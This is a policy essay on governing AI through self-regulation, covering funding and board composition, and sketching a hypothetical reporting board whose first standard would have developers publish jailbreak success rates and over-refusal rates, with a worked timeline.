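FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports complaints that it favors the firms that fund it, and a former enforcement chief's view that its fines are too low. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG, a securities litigation consultancy, identified at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for lawyers who sue brokers, so its count may be high, but labeling no firms is still hard to defend. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must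 Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but says it can't replace public oversight.

A policing body would also hold much more dangerous information than a board that only wrote reporting definitions. It would need access to unreleased models and would collect working attacks on them, which would make it a target for spies. The board could do most of its work without that access or those attacks.

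### Should AI companies pay?

Vinh Nguyen (formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency), Elham Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Kat Duffy would separate three jobs from the start. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compare industry funding of evaluators with the funding of credit-rating agencies before 2008, which earned fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated.

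The first job is to write specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies should not fund this work. The second is to build shared testing tools, which companies could fund through an industry engineering consortium such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. The third is to evaluate models, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest assigning to organizations with a record of public-interest work, for example by combining the security expertise of the research institute RAND with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would have to commit to several years of both funding and model access in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

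Thomas thinks industry should pay and take part. A skilled AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress neither lets civil servants earn that much nor provides reliable budgets. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass it on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

Suppose the organization needs $30 million and customers spend $300 billion on computing covered by the levy. The rate would be:

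levy rate = budget ÷ computing spending = $30 million ÷ $300 billion = 0.01%

A developer that bought $30 billion of computing would bear $3 million, or a tenth of the budget. Google runs much of its AI on its own computers, so the law would have to count a company's internal use as well as its sales. Otherwise Google, one of the largest developers, could avoid most of the levy.

This arrangement fails the test that Nguyen and colleagues set, because part of the money would still come from AI companies. FASB would fail it too, since the companies that follow its standards fund it through a fee. FASB's history suggests that whether payers can withdraw their money matters more than where the money comes from. A ban on industry money would also require another funder, but Congress can cut a public budget, and some of the largest private donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies.

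But Thomas's case for industry money is strongest for testing, which needs many engineers and a lot of computing. Writing definitions is much cheaper. Twenty engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million a year, which public or charitable money could realistically cover while companies pay for the tests.

The two plans also differ on industry's role in decisions. Under Thomas's plan, developers would elect a minority of the board's governors, and independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but the rule would let industry veto its critics. If there were ten industry governors, as at FINRA, five of them could block any candidate. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a few companies might control those five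 seats.

Industry seats have some value on a board that polices developers, because developers know which practices are feasible and, Thomas argues, will want their rivals inspected. A board that writes definitions can get the same knowledge by consulting developers and testing drafts with them, without giving them votes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the better argument about who should write the criteria, though a compulsory levy would be an acceptable alternative to their ban on industry money.

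### A sketch of a reporting board

The following design is the author's own sketch, and no organization has adopted it. It gives an AI board the same limited role as FASB but a faster procedure.

- **Who writes the criteria:** Seven full-time members, who give up their jobs and investments in developers and evaluation companies. The trustees who appoint them may not work for either kind of company, a stricter rule than the one Congress set for FASB's trustees.
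- **Who pays:** Governments and foundations, under five-year commitments, until a legislature creates a compulsory levy. The budget is $30 million, a little over half of FASB's.
- **Who approves:** Four members can issue a provisional standard, but a lasting one needs five. No agency approves each standard, though a state or federal regulator may recognize the board.
- **Who checks:** An outside auditor, using the board's criteria.
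- **What happens on failure:** The auditor publishes an adverse opinion. The board can't fine a developer or stop a release, but an attorney general could use the opinion in a case about a false statement.

The institution's first standard would apply to any developer that publishes a claim about how well its safeguards stop harmful requests. The developer would have to report the share of simulated attackers who get useful help within one, ten and a hundred attempts. These attackers could do anything an ordinary user could. The developer would also have to name the model version and safeguards it tested, and report how many harmless requests the model refused.

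| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The board votes to start the project and collects the definitions developers already use |
| February 8 | It publishes a draft for 30 days of comment; two teams try the draft on the same model |
| March 10 | Comments close |
| April 7 | The board votes on a provisional standard and publishes its reasons and any dissents |
| June 1 | The standard applies to claims about newly released models |
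| April 2028 | The board reviews the results and starts work on a replacement |
| October 7, 2028 | The standard expires unless five members vote to renew or replace it |

The board would take 86 days to get from its first vote to a standard, still longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The trial in February is the most important step. Suppose each team tests 1,000 attackers, and within ten attempts 120 succeed in one team's test (12%) and 180 in the other's (18%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The records show that the teams scored partial answers differently, so the board adds a scoring guide that counts an answer as useful if it supplies any item on a list that experts wrote before the test. When the teams score their records again, they get 130 and 140 successes. The remaining gap of one percentage point is well within the margin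 of error.

Five members vote for the standard. Two dissent because they expect attackers to use software that can make thousands of attempts cheaply. The board publishes the dissenters' reasons and labels the standard provisional. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend that any new body state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

In July a developer whose system closes an account after three refused requests asks whether it can count every later attempt by the simulated attacker as a failure. An interpretation panel of auditors, evaluators and developers' staff, with developers in the minority, has 14 days to answer. The panel bases its answer on the standard's wording. If an ordinary user can open another account in a few minutes, the simulated attacker must be allowed to do the same. If the developer checks each customer's identity and keeps banned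 customers out, the later attempts count as failures. The answer applies immediately, but the panel takes comments for the next 30 days and corrects it if necessary.

The developer publishes its percentages, scoring method and exclusions, but puts the harmful requests and successful attacks in a confidential annex. The auditor sees the whole annex, and CAISI sees the parts that matter for national security. The public report must state how many attacks the annex contains and why the developer withheld them. Nguyen and colleagues propose three similar tiers: public ratings, findings confidential to the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The board doesn't keep a copy of the annex, so a thief couldn't get every developer's weaknesses from one place.

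If the dissenters have turned out to be right by the time of the April 2028 review, the board could replace the three attempt counts with a fixed budget. Developers might then report, for example, the share of attackers who succeed after spending $100 on computing. They would run both tests on one model before October so that the two sets of results could be compared.

### Where the sketch is weakest

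The standard's greatest weakness is that developers could ignore it. It applies only to those that publish a claim about their safeguards, so a developer with a poor result could say nothing. GAAP works partly because a listed company can't choose to leave out its income statement. Fixing this would take a law requiring the measure or a large customer insisting on it. Thomas suggests making compliance with approved standards a condition of federal contracts, which the president could do without Congress. But the same president could drop the condition, and the companies behind SAFA might prefer criteria they wrote themselves.

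The board's funding is also doubtful. Five-year commitments are better than annual donations, but the board would have to start asking for renewals after three or four years. If no levy existed by then, the board might avoid standards that its main donors disliked.

The short timetable favors developers, which can assign staff to answer a draft within 30 days. A university laboratory or a patients' group may not be able to. The board could pay some outsiders to comment, but the trial would still cover only one model and two teams. The standard would also impose a new measurement, which is much more likely than a change like the IASB's five-week rent amendment to contain a mistake that nobody notices until companies use it.

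The expiry date prevents an obsolete test from lasting for years, but it also allows three of the seven members to end a standard by refusing both to renew and to replace it. Letting four members renew a standard once, for six months, would reduce this risk, though it would keep a bad standard in force a little longer.

Because the annex is confidential, the public must rely on auditors, and few people yet have the skills to do this work. An auditor who understands biological weapons and AI attacks may well have worked for the developer or hope to work there. The board could write rules about such conflicts, but it would have no inspectors to enforce them. Enforcing them would require a second institution, like the PCAOB, with its own budget and legal powers.
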